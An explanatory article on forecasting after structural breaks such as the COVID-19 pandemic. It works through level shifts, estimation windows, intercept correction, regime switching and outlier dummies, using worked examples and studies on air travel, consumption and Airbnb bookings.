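# Forecasting after structural breaks such as pandemics: reference values, recovery assumptions and how well they did

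## What a structural break does to a forecast

A structural break is a change in the process that generates a series of figures, so that relations estimated on earlier data no longer hold. Wars, new laws, financial crises and pandemics can all cause one. Nearly every forecast depends on the future resembling the past in some respect. After a break, forecasters have very little data on the new conditions, and most of their record describes conditions that may be gone. The COVID-19 pandemic put forecasters of travel, deaths, output and jobs in that position within a few weeks in 2020.

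Air travel in the United States is a clear example. By February 2020, the monthly number of passengers on US airlines had been higher than a year earlier for 29 months in a row, usually by 3 to 6 per cent. Then, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020), the large airlines carried 3.0 million passengers in April, against 76.1 million a year earlier. The previous low, in records that go back to 1974, was 14.6 million in February 1975. The bureau's *May 2020 U.S. Airline Traffic Data* (2020) put the May figure at 8.4 million, 89.6 per cent below May 2019. A forecast of 4 per cent growth on May 2019 would have been about 85 million. The bureau had also scheduled estimates for June and July, but withheld them because they were statistical forecasts from previous trends and took no account of the virus. It also withheld its seasonally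 adjusted figures.

An airline planning crews for the next summer still had to make a forecast. Anyone forecasting this series in July 2020 had to decide four things that the data alone could not settle. The first was whether to use the years of steady growth, the two catastrophic months, or a weighted mix. The second was whether "normal" meant the 2019 figure or the higher one that another year of growth would have produced. The third was how far and how fast passengers would return. The bureau noted in *Air Traffic Data, May 2020* (2020) that May's total was more than twice April's, which was equally consistent with a quick rebound and a slow recovery from almost nothing. (USAFacts' *How has COVID-19 impacted air travel?* reported that September traffic was still 65 per cent below its 2019 level.) The fourth was what to learn from other cases, such as the slump after the attacks of September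 2001, given that no earlier fall on record was anywhere near this size.

### Forecasts as extrapolation

A statistical forecast estimates a pattern from past data and extends it into the future. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write it as a function of a set of parameters and the information available up to the forecast origin, which is the last known data point. The horizon is the distance from the origin to the target date. The simplest version is the no-change forecast, which requires no estimation and repeats the latest observation at every horizon. An autoregression predicts a series from its own recent values. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several series together, each from the past values of all of them. For example, a VAR of passengers and fares would predict next month's values of both from this month's values of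 both.

All of this works as long as the parameters describe the future as well as they described the past. A shock can upset that in several ways, or seem to:

- An outlier is an extreme observation that leaves the later course of the series unchanged. A storm closes airports for a week, and the next month traffic is back.
- A level shift moves the average around which the series fluctuates to a new value, where it stays. Some business travellers switch to video calls for good.
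- A trend change alters the rate of growth, so the gap from the old path widens every month.
- Changed seasonality moves or flattens the yearly peaks and troughs.
- Changed variance makes the series more or less erratic around the same average.

Hewamalage and colleagues class outliers apart from the rest, under non-normality, since one freak value need not mean that the process itself has changed.

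Many real shocks fall between an outlier and a level shift. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, model them as a "temporary change", whose initial effect is multiplied by a constant δ each period. With δ at 0.7, the value they recommend, a series that initially drops 30 below its old course is 21 below it one period later, then 14.7, then 10.3. The outlier and the level shift are the limiting cases, with the effect vanishing after one period when δ is 0 and never fading when δ is 1.

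All of these look the same when the first bad figure comes in, because the drop is 30 whatever the value of δ. Only later observations give information about δ. Chen and Liu show that the estimated effects of all their outlier types are equal at the last data point, so no statistic computed from the series can tell the types apart there.

When statistical offices faced this problem in March 2020, Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) advised them to treat the first crisis figures at least as an outlier, and to revise that to a temporary change or a level shift once data for later months were available. It noted that calling them an outlier assumes the underlying trend is unaffected. It also warned against treating the drop as seasonal, which would have implied a similar outbreak at the same time every year, but allowed that the seasonal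 pattern might change later.

Formal tests detect breaks even more slowly. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, note that standard break tests hold back 5 to 15 per cent of the sample, so they cannot detect a very recent break. With ten years of monthly data, they cannot detect a break in the last 6 to 18 months. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) reports that untreated level shifts and temporary changes make point forecasts considerably less accurate, by an amount that depends partly on how long before the forecast origin they occurred.

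### The arithmetic of a level shift

Suppose a series has averaged 100 for years, and that after any disturbance 0.8 of the gap from that average survives into the next period. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, give the forecasting formula for a model of this kind:

forecast *h* periods ahead = μ + ρʰ × (latest value − μ)

Here μ is the mean the model reverts to (the "equilibrium mean"), and ρ is the share of the gap that remains after each period. So μ is 100 and ρ is 0.8.

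Now suppose the true mean falls to 70 and the series settles there, while the model still uses a mean of 100. The gap is 30. Under the model, 24 of that gap should remain after one period and 12.3 after four, so the forecasts are 76 and 87.7. The table compares these forecasts with the no-change forecast and two possible outcomes, leaving out random noise.

| Periods ahead | Model forecast | No-change forecast | Outcome if the mean is now 70 | Outcome if the series is returning to 100 |
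|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0 | 70 | 70 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 80.8 | 70 | 70 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 84.6 | 70 | 70 | 84.6 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 70 | 70 | 87.7 |

If the mean has fallen from 100 to 70, the model's forecast is 6 too high one period ahead and almost 18 too high four periods ahead. A period later the series is still at 70, and the model again forecasts 76. These errors never average out, because every new forecast starts from 70 and rises toward 100.

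If the shock was temporary and the old mean and the old 0.8 still hold, the same forecasts are exactly right, and the no-change forecast misses by 6 after one period and by almost 18 after four. The forecaster cannot tell from the figure 70 which outcome column applies, which is why methods designed for permanent breaks can do harm after a temporary one.

A change in either the intercept or ρ can shift the mean. In a simple autoregression, the mean equals the intercept divided by 1 − ρ, which here is 20 / 0.2 = 100. It drops to 70 if the intercept falls to 14 with ρ unchanged, or if ρ falls from 0.8 to about 0.71 with the intercept unchanged. *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series* (Altansukh and Osborn, 2021) makes the same point for a VAR, where a change in either the intercepts or the coefficients moves the long-run means. The paper treats breaks in the variance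 separately, since the size of the random errors can change at a different date from the coefficients, or without any change in them.

Re-estimating a model on data that include the shock sometimes improves its forecasts, more or less by accident, even when the model fits the shock period badly. Castle and colleagues fitted a one-lag autoregression to monthly UK GDP from January 2019 to December 2020. It fitted those two years very badly but forecast the next 18 months well, one month at a time. A version with seven extra variables marking the lockdown shocks fitted the past closely but forecast badly. They explain the first model's success by arguing that an unmodelled shift pushes the estimate of ρ, the coefficient on the previous month's value, towards 1, where the forecast no longer depends on the old mean. They are less certain why the second model forecast badly, and list overfitting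 and bad luck among the possible reasons.

### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry built a theory of forecast failure on this kind of arithmetic. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008), they define failure as forecasts that are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data or its earlier record. Forecasts of a volatile series can be poor for decades without failing in this sense, because the model's poor fit to past data already implied large errors.

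Clements and Hendry argue, largely by elimination, that a sudden collapse in forecast accuracy means the process being forecast has changed. Omitting a relevant variable or estimating a coefficient imprecisely makes forecasts worse, but it also worsens the fit to past data. As long as the process stays the same, the forecasts will on average be about as good as that fit, so these mistakes cannot explain a sudden collapse. Overfitting makes the fit look better than the forecasts will be, but Clements and Hendry argue that this effect is too small to matter much unless the sample is very short for the number of variables.

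Researchers simulated a two-variable VAR to find out which changes matter. In one run, they changed every intercept and every dynamic coefficient by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors, but kept the long-run means the same. The resulting series look almost identical to those from a run with no break. In another run, they moved only the means, by just three standard deviations, and the series jumped visibly. Such a jump also differs from an extreme draw from a "fat-tailed" distribution, one in which extreme values are fairly common, because values after a shift in the mean keep falling on the same side of the old average, while the value after an extreme draw can easily fall on the other side.

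Clements and Hendry's real-world example is UK M1, roughly the stock of cash and current-account money. From 1984 banks paid interest on retail sight deposits, which made holding M1 much cheaper and shifted its long-run level. Their model, estimated on data up to mid-1985, left out the new interest rate. Its equation for M1 had been stable for almost a decade, but over the next four years its one-quarter-ahead forecasts systematically showed real M1 falling, during the fastest rise on record.

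Clements and Hendry rely on a decade of earlier work for the general claim that mean shifts cause most forecast failures, which one simulated system and one money equation do not establish. The claim concerns lasting shifts. They grant that a shift may be temporary, but take the frequency of systematic failure as a sign that many last. The Economics Observatory, a British site where economists answer policy questions, names shifts in the mean and changes in long-run trends as the main sources of systematic error. Its example is the productivity forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster.

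Changes in ρ are harmless in the simulation because the series is near its mean when they happen, which leaves hardly any gap for ρ to act on. In mid-2020 the gap was enormous, so a pandemic strains this part of the theory. If the earlier series starts at 70 and its true mean stays at 100, but recovery slows so that 0.95 of the gap survives each period instead of 0.8, the series stands at about 75.6 four periods later. The model's forecast was 87.7, an error of about 12 even though the mean has not shifted. Castle and colleagues' updated list of error sources has a term of this form, a change in ρ multiplied by the distance between the starting point and the mean, although they derive it for a series still moving to a new mean. After a very deep shock, a wrong assumption about the speed of recovery can therefore cause about as large an error as a wrong assumption about its end point.

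### Measuring the damage

An error of 6 or 18 is hard to judge without knowing how hard the series is to forecast in ordinary times. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, therefore proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It is the average size of the forecast errors divided by the average size of a simple benchmark's errors on the training data. The benchmark is usually the one-step no-change forecast. Suppose the training data are 100, 102, 99, 101 and 98. The no-change forecast misses by 2, 3, 2 and 3, or 2.5 on average. The four model errors after the level shift average 12.3, so the MASE is 4.9, which means the forecasts missed by about five times the usual one-step error.

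The MASE depends heavily on where the training data end. If they include the crash itself, the fall from 98 to 70, the average benchmark error rises to 7.6 and the same forecasts have a MASE of 1.6. Anyone comparing MASE figures from the pandemic years needs to know whether the training data included the crash.

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. *Prediction intervals*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives the usual calculation as the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the errors are normally distributed, the multiple for a 95 per cent interval is 1.96, so a forecast of 76 with a standard deviation of 2.5 has an interval from 71.1 to 80.9.

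Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast's prediction intervals. On average, 95 per cent intervals should contain 19 of every 20 outcomes. If they contain only 16, coverage is 80 per cent. Some shortfall is normal even without a structural break. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, observes that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts are often less accurate than the fit to past data suggests. *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a piece by Hyndman reposted on R-bloggers, cites a 2002 study in which nominal 95 per cent intervals from one common family of models covered between 71 and 87 per cent of outcomes.

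A level shift reduces the interval's coverage far more than that. In the worked example, every one-step forecast is 6 too high on average, while the interval reaches only 4.9 below the forecast. An outcome lands inside only when the random error pushes it up by at least 1.1, which happens about one time in three. For UK M1, Clements and Hendry's model produced 16 quarterly forecasts with 95 per cent intervals. About 15 of the 16 outcomes should have fallen inside, but almost all fell outside.

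## Forecasting when the old level may not return

If a series has settled at a new level, forecasters can drop the old data and re-estimate the model on the data since the break. Six months after a shock, however, they would have only six monthly figures, too few to estimate the new level reliably or to cover a full seasonal cycle. Forecasters have devised many methods that adjust quickly to the new level with less noise than re-estimating on so few figures, and nearly all of these methods assume that the change will last.

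### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, asked how far back the data should reach when the aim is an accurate forecast. In the simplest case, the forecast is just the average of the observations in the window. Their formula then becomes:

mean squared error = σ² × [1 + (v₁/v)² × δ² + 1/v]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, v₁ is the number of pre-break observations in the window, v is the window's total length, and δ is the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The 1 stands for the noise in the month being forecast, which no method can remove. The middle term is the squared bias, which grows with the share of pre-break data. The last term is the variance of the average, which shrinks as the window gets longer.

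The table applies the formula to a series with six post-break months and σ² equal to 1.

| Pre-break months kept | Error if the shift is half a standard deviation | Error if the shift is two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| 12 | 1.17 | 2.83 |
| 60 | 1.22 | 4.32 |

After the small shift, keeping three old months helps a little, but keeping a whole year is no better than keeping no old data. After the larger shift, keeping any old months makes the forecast less accurate. The best share of old data in the window is 1/(2v₂δ²), where v₂ is the number of post-break observations and δ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. With six post-break months and a shift of half a standard deviation, the best share is one third, or three months out of nine. If the result is 1 or more, as it is here for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the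 forecaster should keep the entire history. Old data are also more useful if the series was less noisy before the break than after it.

In the earlier example of a fall from 100 to 70, with noise of 2.5, δ is 12. Including a single old month would raise the error from 1.17 to 4.08. The trade-off therefore matters for the modest shift that may remain once most of the shock has passed, such as business travel settling a few per cent below its old level, and not for the crash itself.

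Even then the gain is hard to achieve, because the formula depends on the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated 5,000 samples for each of several kinds of break. When the break changed the model's coefficients, their trade-off rule generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break date.

### Averaging over windows

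A forecaster who does not trust any single window can take a simple average of forecasts from windows of different lengths. If the minimum length is three months, for example, the first forecast uses the last three months of data, the second uses the last four, and so on back to the start of the data. Recent months appear in more windows than older ones, so they get more weight in the average, and the forecaster does not have to date the break.

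Suppose the data are six months at 100 followed by six at 70. The four shortest windows give 70, the longer ones give between 74.3 and 85, and the average of all ten is 76.2. This is much better than the full-sample average of 85, but still about 6 too high half a year after the break.

The simulations show the same weakness. In one set, the break came three quarters of the way through a sample of 100 and changed the effect of one variable on another. When the change was large, using only the data after the estimated break date cut the mean squared error to 0.40 of the full-sample figure, while averaging over windows cut it to 0.56. When the change was half as large, averaging did better, at 0.79 against 0.86. With no break, averaging raised the error by 3 per cent. But Pesaran and Timmermann held the long-run means fixed throughout, so these figures don't cover shifts in those means, which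 Clements and Hendry blame for most forecast failures.

Altansukh and Osborn propose averaging only over start dates that fall inside a confidence set for the break date. A large break is easy to date, so the set is narrow and the forecast uses almost entirely post-break data. Forecasters knew when the COVID-19 break began, but had trouble judging when the new conditions had settled enough to be worth estimating.

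### Mixing full-sample and post-break estimates

Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah, in *Efficient Prediction under Model Instabilities*, keep all the old data but give them less weight. They estimate the model twice, once on the full sample and once on the post-break data, and combine the results:

combined estimate = w × full-sample estimate + (1 − w) × post-break estimate

The best weight w on the full-sample forecast is the reduction in variance from using the full sample, divided by the sum of that reduction and the squared bias the full sample adds. For a plain average, this is 1/(1 + δ²v₁v₂/v), where δ is the shift in standard deviations and v₁, v₂ and v are the numbers of old, new and total observations. With 60 old months, six new ones and a shift of half a standard deviation, w is 0.42 and the mean squared error is 1.10, lower than for the post-break average (1.17) or the best single window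 (1.14). If the shift is two standard deviations, w falls to 0.04 and the old data have little effect on the forecast.

Those figures assume the size of the shift is known. Lee and colleagues also simulated 1,000 samples of 100 observations with a break after the 60th. With eight explanatory variables and equal noise before and after the break, the combined estimator's mean squared error was 9 per cent below the post-break estimator's when the coefficients had not changed. The advantage was 2 per cent when each coefficient had moved by 0.5, and 0.4 per cent when each had moved by 1. The combined estimator therefore helps most when the forecaster has reacted to a break that did not happen.

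In a 2022 journal article, Lee, Parsaeian and Ullah used the data to set the weight, with a statistic that measures how far apart the two estimates are, and applied the method to output growth in nine industrial economies. Niccum (2022), in *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks*, quotes Parsaeian as saying that using it has "no cost", since at worst it equals the post-break estimator. That claim compares the method only with the post-break estimator, and matching that estimator guarantees little if the shock is fading, because the post-break estimate is then a poor guide itself.

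### Correcting, differencing and smoothing

Other methods leave the estimation alone and change how the forecast responds to the latest figures.

Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the example of the lasting fall to 70, the error is −6 every month. Adding this to the intercept lowers it from 20 to 14, so the model now reverts to 70 and its forecasts are right at every horizon, without being re-estimated.

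Differencing removes the mean from the model. The simplest case is the no-change forecast, which assumes that the next change will be zero. A double-differenced forecast assumes that the next change will equal the last one. Eklund and colleagues note that the econometrician David Hendry has often recommended such models, which may be biased but are less affected by breaks.

Exponential smoothing updates an estimate of the level each month. The new estimate is α times the latest observation plus 1 − α times the old estimate, where α is the smoothing weight. After a level shift, a share 1 − α of the gap between the estimate and the new level remains after each update. With α at 0.8, 4 per cent of the gap is left after two months, compared with 64 per cent when α is 0.2.

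The table shows the results of applying these methods to the drop from 100 to 70. As before, the outcome stays at 70 if the shift is permanent, and rises to 76 and then 80.8 if the series is returning to 100. The last column shows the one-month error variance in calm times, relative to that of the correct model.

| Method | First forecast | Second forecast, permanent shift | Second forecast, series returning | Error variance in calm times |
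|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the old mean | 76 | 76 | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| Same, with intercept correction | 46 | 70 | 80.8 | 2.0 |
| No change | 70 | 70 | 76 | 1.1 |
| Double-differenced | 40 | 70 | 82 | 2.4 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.8 | 76 | 71.2 | 76 | 1.1 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 94 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 1.7 |

Intercept correction and double-differencing both fail badly in the first month, because the latest error and the latest change are the crash itself. A forecaster who applied either one mechanically in April 2020 would have predicted a second crash in May. From the second month on, both do well in either scenario. In calm times, however, intercept correction doubles the error variance, because each forecast also carries the previous month's noise. Averaging the last three errors would cut the added variance to a third, but the correction would then take three months to reach its full size.

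The accuracy these methods lose in calm times also depends on the series. This one is persistent, with 0.8 of any gap remaining after each month, so the latest value is informative and the no-change forecast loses little. If the months were unrelated apart from a fixed mean, the no-change forecast would double the error variance and double-differencing would multiply it by six. This is one reason no single smoothing weight suits every series. Eklund and colleagues cite earlier work in which the results of exponential weighting were sensitive to the chosen rate. They also cite a comparison by Clark and McCracken in which averaging across models was consistently among the best approaches, while fixed rolling windows and exponentially discounted regressions were among the worst.

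### Regime switching

A regime-switching model has two or more states, each with its own mean, and fixed monthly probabilities of moving between them. Suppose the normal state has a mean of 100 and the slump state a mean of 70. Each month, a slump has a 10 per cent chance of ending, and a normal period has a 2 per cent chance of turning into a slump. If the model identifies a slump this month, its forecast for next month is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73. Four months ahead, the probability of being in a slump, either the same one or a new one, is about two thirds, and the forecast is 80.

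The model adapts almost at once because it already includes the lower level and only has to detect the switch to it. This works only if the data include earlier slumps from which to estimate the 70 and the 10 per cent, which is a reasonable requirement for ordinary recessions. But in spring 2020 air travel entered a state with no precedent on record, so forecasters had no data from which to estimate how long it would last. The model also can't represent a permanent shift to a level never seen before, because it assumes an eventual return.

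### A simulated level shift

Real breaks come with too many other changes to show how quickly each forecasting method recovers. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) therefore used simulated data in *SynForecast*. They generated monthly panels of 300 seasonal series, each 144 months long, then copied each series and shifted the copy's level from a chosen month onward by three times the typical standard deviation of the series. They forecast the last 18 months of both versions and repeated the exercise five times.

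They compared three methods. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits several kinds of exponential smoothing to the whole history and picks one automatically. NHITS is a small neural network that takes only the last 18 months as input. Without a break, MASE was 1.01 for Seasonal Naive, 0.81 for AutoETS and 0.72 for NHITS. The table shows how much the shift added to each method's MASE.

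| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |

Six months after the shift, AutoETS had almost fully recovered, while the error of the other two methods had more than doubled. The arithmetic for Seasonal Naive is simple. Half of the last twelve months predate the shift, so 12 of its 18 forecasts repeat the old level. It does exactly as badly as when the shift arrives six months into the forecast period, which also leaves 12 months wrong. The network was the most accurate method in calm conditions but lost the most accuracy after a recent break, which left it about level with Seasonal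 Naive. (Its figure for a shift 18 months back is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23.)

With only one monthly figure after the shift, all three methods failed, and AutoETS had lost almost as much accuracy as Seasonal Naive. The design favours methods that adapt quickly, because every simulated shift is permanent and treating it as permanent too soon is never penalised. Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that develops the software. They warn that the results for their small network may not carry over to large pretrained forecasting models.

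### A gradual shift in Airbnb bookings

Behaviour rarely shifts to a new level all at once. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, models a transition that takes several months. The data are monthly Airbnb bookings in four world regions, split into ten shares by how far ahead guests book, from the same month to nine or more months ahead. The model uses a Dirichlet distribution so that the forecast shares always add up to one.

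The model describes the break by its direction (which shares gain and which lose), its size and a "logistic gate", an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and sets how much of the shift has happened. For month *t*, the curve starts from

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − τ)))

where τ locates the transition and κ sets its speed. Katz rescales the curve so that the gate is exactly 0 in the last month before the break. With κ at 1 and τ two months after that month, the gate stands at 17 per cent in the first month, then 43, 69 and 86. A large κ turns it into a sudden step.

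Katz compared this model with one that ignored the break and one that applied the full shift at once from March 2020. Katz re-estimated each model for every forecast origin from July 2020 to January 2021, using only data from earlier months. The forecast intervals were meant to cover 80 per cent of outcomes.

| Months ahead (number of forecasts) | Measure | No break | Sudden step | Logistic gate |
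|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (28) | Average error, percentage points | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| | Coverage | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| 3 (20) | Average error, percentage points | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| | Coverage | 39% | 58% | 75% |
| 6 (8) | Average error, percentage points | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | Coverage | 44% | 56% | 75% |

Allowing for the break in either form improved the forecasts. The gate's main advantage was in the intervals, because the model includes uncertainty about how far the transition has gone. The sudden step gave better point forecasts six months ahead, probably because most of the transition was over by then.

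The gate can only rise, which is a problem when behaviour moves back towards its old level. Katz's second test used the length of stays in three regions, where the share of stays of 28 nights or more jumped in mid-2020 and then partly reverted. One month ahead, the sudden step had an average error of 0.7 percentage points and interval coverage of 83 per cent, compared with 0.8 points and 86 per cent for the gate. Katz recommends the gate when reliable intervals matter most and the change is likely to go in one direction, and the step when point accuracy matters most or a reversal is possible.

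A short post-break sample can support only a simple model. When Katz let every share's past affect every other share, which added 144 parameters, coverage one month ahead fell from 80 to 45 per cent and the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

An Airbnb employee designed the model years after the event and tested it on past data, so these are not forecasts made in advance. The 28 one-month forecasts also cover only seven months of a single worldwide shock, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent trials.

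### Noise, seasonality and combining forecasts

The standard objection to fast adaptation is that most surprises are noise. A forecaster who moves the level after every surprise will adjust faster to the rare break, but will forecast less accurately in ordinary months. The calm-time column above shows roughly how much accuracy is lost, with error variance ranging from about 10 per cent higher to well over double.

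Seasonality makes short post-break samples harder to use. An airline that re-estimated its model on April to September 2020 could not have separated the recovery from the usual summer peak. A no-change forecast made in August carries the August peak into the autumn. The usual solution is to estimate the seasonal pattern from the pre-shock years, remove it from the data, forecast the level from recent months, and put the pattern back. Altansukh and Osborn do something similar with formal tests. After detecting a break, they test each coefficient separately, hold the one with the least significant change constant across the break, re-estimate, and repeat until every remaining change is significant. The stable coefficients are then estimated from the full history. With only a few post-break months, however, a real change in seasonality would be easy to miss.

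Combining forecasts limits the error from choosing the wrong method. In the running example, the model with the old mean forecasts 76 and the no-change forecast is 70, and one of them will be exactly right. Their average, 73, misses by 3 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected squared error is 9 for the average and 18 for either forecast alone. Four months ahead, the average misses by about 9 and the wrong forecast by almost 18. Eklund and colleagues find that no method is best everywhere, but that averaging is sometimes the best option and is only slightly less accurate when there is no break.

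Averaging a seasonal forecast with a flat one halves the seasonal swing, so each forecast should include the seasonal pattern before they are averaged. Equal weights are only a default. A forecaster who sees a three in four chance of a return to 100 should give the forecast that assumes it a weight of three quarters, which makes the combined forecast for the next month 74.5.

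## How much the shock-period data should count

The methods in the previous section rely heavily on the newest data because they assume that the change will last. If the shock is temporary, those months are the least typical in the record, and the forecaster has to decide how much they should count. The decision matters long after the crisis, because a model estimated in 2030 on data since 1990 will still include the spring of 2020.

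### Why a few months can outweigh decades

Forecasters usually fit a model by least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Because the errors are squared, one error 70 times the usual size counts as much as 4,900 ordinary ones.

The series in the earlier examples has a mean of 100, a ρ of 0.8 and random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5. If it drops to 70 for one month after ten ordinary years of monthly data, then returns to 100 in the last month of the sample, the estimate of ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.56. With the mean held at 100, the estimate is the sum of each month's gap from the mean times the previous month's gap, divided by the sum of the squared previous gaps. Over the ordinary years, the two sums are about 1,667 and 2,083. The crash adds 900 to the second sum and nothing to the first. If the series had instead stayed at 70 in the last month,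 the first sum would have gained 900 as well, and the estimate would have risen to 0.86.

That crash measures 12 standard deviations, and some of the shocks of 2020 were much larger. US payroll employment fell by about 15 per cent from March to April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous largest monthly fall (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*). Real income rose by about 12 per cent in the same month, three times the previous record, whereas income and jobs tend to fall together in an ordinary recession. In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, Ng (2021) calculated that an index of US activity was 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 financial crisis. A standard outlier adjustment reduced the 2020 figure only to 13.

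Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, estimated that the shocks to the US economy in March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times their usual size. When the shocks are squared, those three months count as much as 5,589 ordinary months. The sample had only about 375 other months, going back to 1988, so the three months make up 94 per cent of the sum of squared shocks. When Lenza and Primiceri estimated their VAR on all the data without adjustment, its predicted responses to a rise in unemployment exploded.

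Counting the shock months in full distorts the estimates for some series more than others. Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, fitted a VAR to eight monthly US series from 1975 to 2022, of which March to August 2020 makes up about 1 per cent. Counting those six months in full raised the coefficient of consumption on its own previous value, lowered the same coefficient for employment and unemployment, and barely changed it for share prices and consumer prices. In forecasts made at the end of 2022, unemployment rose to about 4.5 per cent by the end of 2023 with the six months counted in full, and to about 4 per cent with them heavily discounted.

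Extreme months distort a model's coefficients. They also raise the estimated size of future errors, which widens the prediction intervals, and the forecast may start from the latest extreme value. Many treatments correct the coefficients but leave the intervals or the starting point uncorrected.

### Leaving the months out

The simplest treatment is to delete the extreme months, but in a model with lags each month is both a value to be explained and a predictor of the next month. In the example, all the distortion in ρ comes from the month after the crash, when a value of 100 follows one of 70, so deleting only the crash month's own equation would leave the estimate at 0.56. Marking the crash month as missing removes it from both places, and some models can continue by estimating the missing value.

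Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, marked March 2020 to October 2022 as missing in the monthly number of short-term visitors to Australia, then made a 12-month forecast at the end of each year from 2019 to 2022. Australia closed its borders in March 2020, and arrivals fell to 2,250 in April. The borders officially reopened in February 2022. The forecasts for 2021 and 2022 show what might have happened without the pandemic, so they would not have helped an airline plan for actual demand. The forecast for 2023 was much better than those two, even though it had only two months of data from after the gap, but its prediction intervals were too narrow.

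### Dummy variables

A dummy variable equals 1 in one month and 0 in all others. A month with its own dummy can be fitted perfectly, so its equation has no influence on the other coefficients. The forecast depends on how the dummy enters the model. An innovational dummy treats the extreme value as a very large shock whose effects fade at the model's usual speed. An additive dummy treats it as a deviation in that month alone and removes it from the series, so the forecast starts from an estimate of where the series would otherwise have been. If the latest figure is 70, the forecast for the next month is 76 with an innovational dummy and 100 with an additive one.

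Boug, Hungnes and Kurita compared the two in *Getting Back on Track* (Statistics Norway, 2024), using Norwegian household consumption, which fell by almost 20 per cent in the first half of 2020 while incomes kept growing. They fitted a VAR of consumption, income and wealth to quarterly data from 1983, with a dummy for each quarter from 2020 Q1 to 2022 Q1. The additive version put consumption about 17 per cent below its no-shock path in the second quarter of 2020, 1 per cent below at the end of 2021, and 7 per cent below in early 2022, when Omicron brought back restrictions.

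The table shows the root mean squared errors of their consumption forecasts up to the second quarter of 2024. The model uses logarithms, so the figures are approximate percentages.

| Last quarter of data | Additive dummies | Innovational dummies | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022, still disrupted | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter of 2022, back to normal | 4.9 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

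Additive dummies were barely better than no correction for forecasts made from the disrupted quarter, but far better for forecasts made one normal quarter later. The model uses six quarters of past values, so without the dummies its forecasts still depended partly on the slump and the rebound.

Boug and colleagues also derive the expected errors for a series that returns to its old course as soon as the shock ends. With innovational dummies or no correction, the next forecast is wrong on average by ρ times the last deviation, an error of 24 in the running example. Additive dummies remove this bias, but the starting point then has to be forecast from the last normal month, and it becomes more uncertain the longer the shock lasts. After nine extreme months, the mean squared error of the next forecast is 2.7 times that of an ordinary forecast with additive dummies and about 93 times with innovational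 dummies. Innovational dummies would have the smaller error only if the last extreme value were within about 1.7 standard deviations of the series' normal course.

This result depends on consumption recovering quickly. Boug and colleagues suggest that innovational dummies may suit wars and financial crises better, since economies can take a long time to recover from them. They also chose the nine quarters after seeing that consumption had recovered by mid-2022. A forecaster using additive dummies in early 2021 would have predicted an immediate return to normal, but by the model's later estimates, consumption in the next quarter was still about 11 per cent below what it would have been without the shock.

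A single dummy variable can also cover a whole shock period and give it its own level. For the Australian visitors, Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar combined such a dummy with a rising linear trend from October 2021 to capture the reopening. The forecasts were relatively good for 2021 but particularly poor for 2022, because the model had only three months of data to estimate the trend's slope and greatly overestimated it.

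The single dummy did better on daily pedestrian counts from 25 sensors in Melbourne, which had six lockdowns of between 5 and 111 days. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar made weekly forecasts throughout 2020 and 2021. A model with a dummy for lockdown days was slightly better than one without, except around the first lockdown, when many people started staying at home more than a week before it began and were slow to return afterwards. In later lockdowns, the model could be fitted to data from earlier ones. It was also given the lockdown dates for the week being forecast, which a forecaster at the time might not have known.

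### Replacing the figures or giving them less weight

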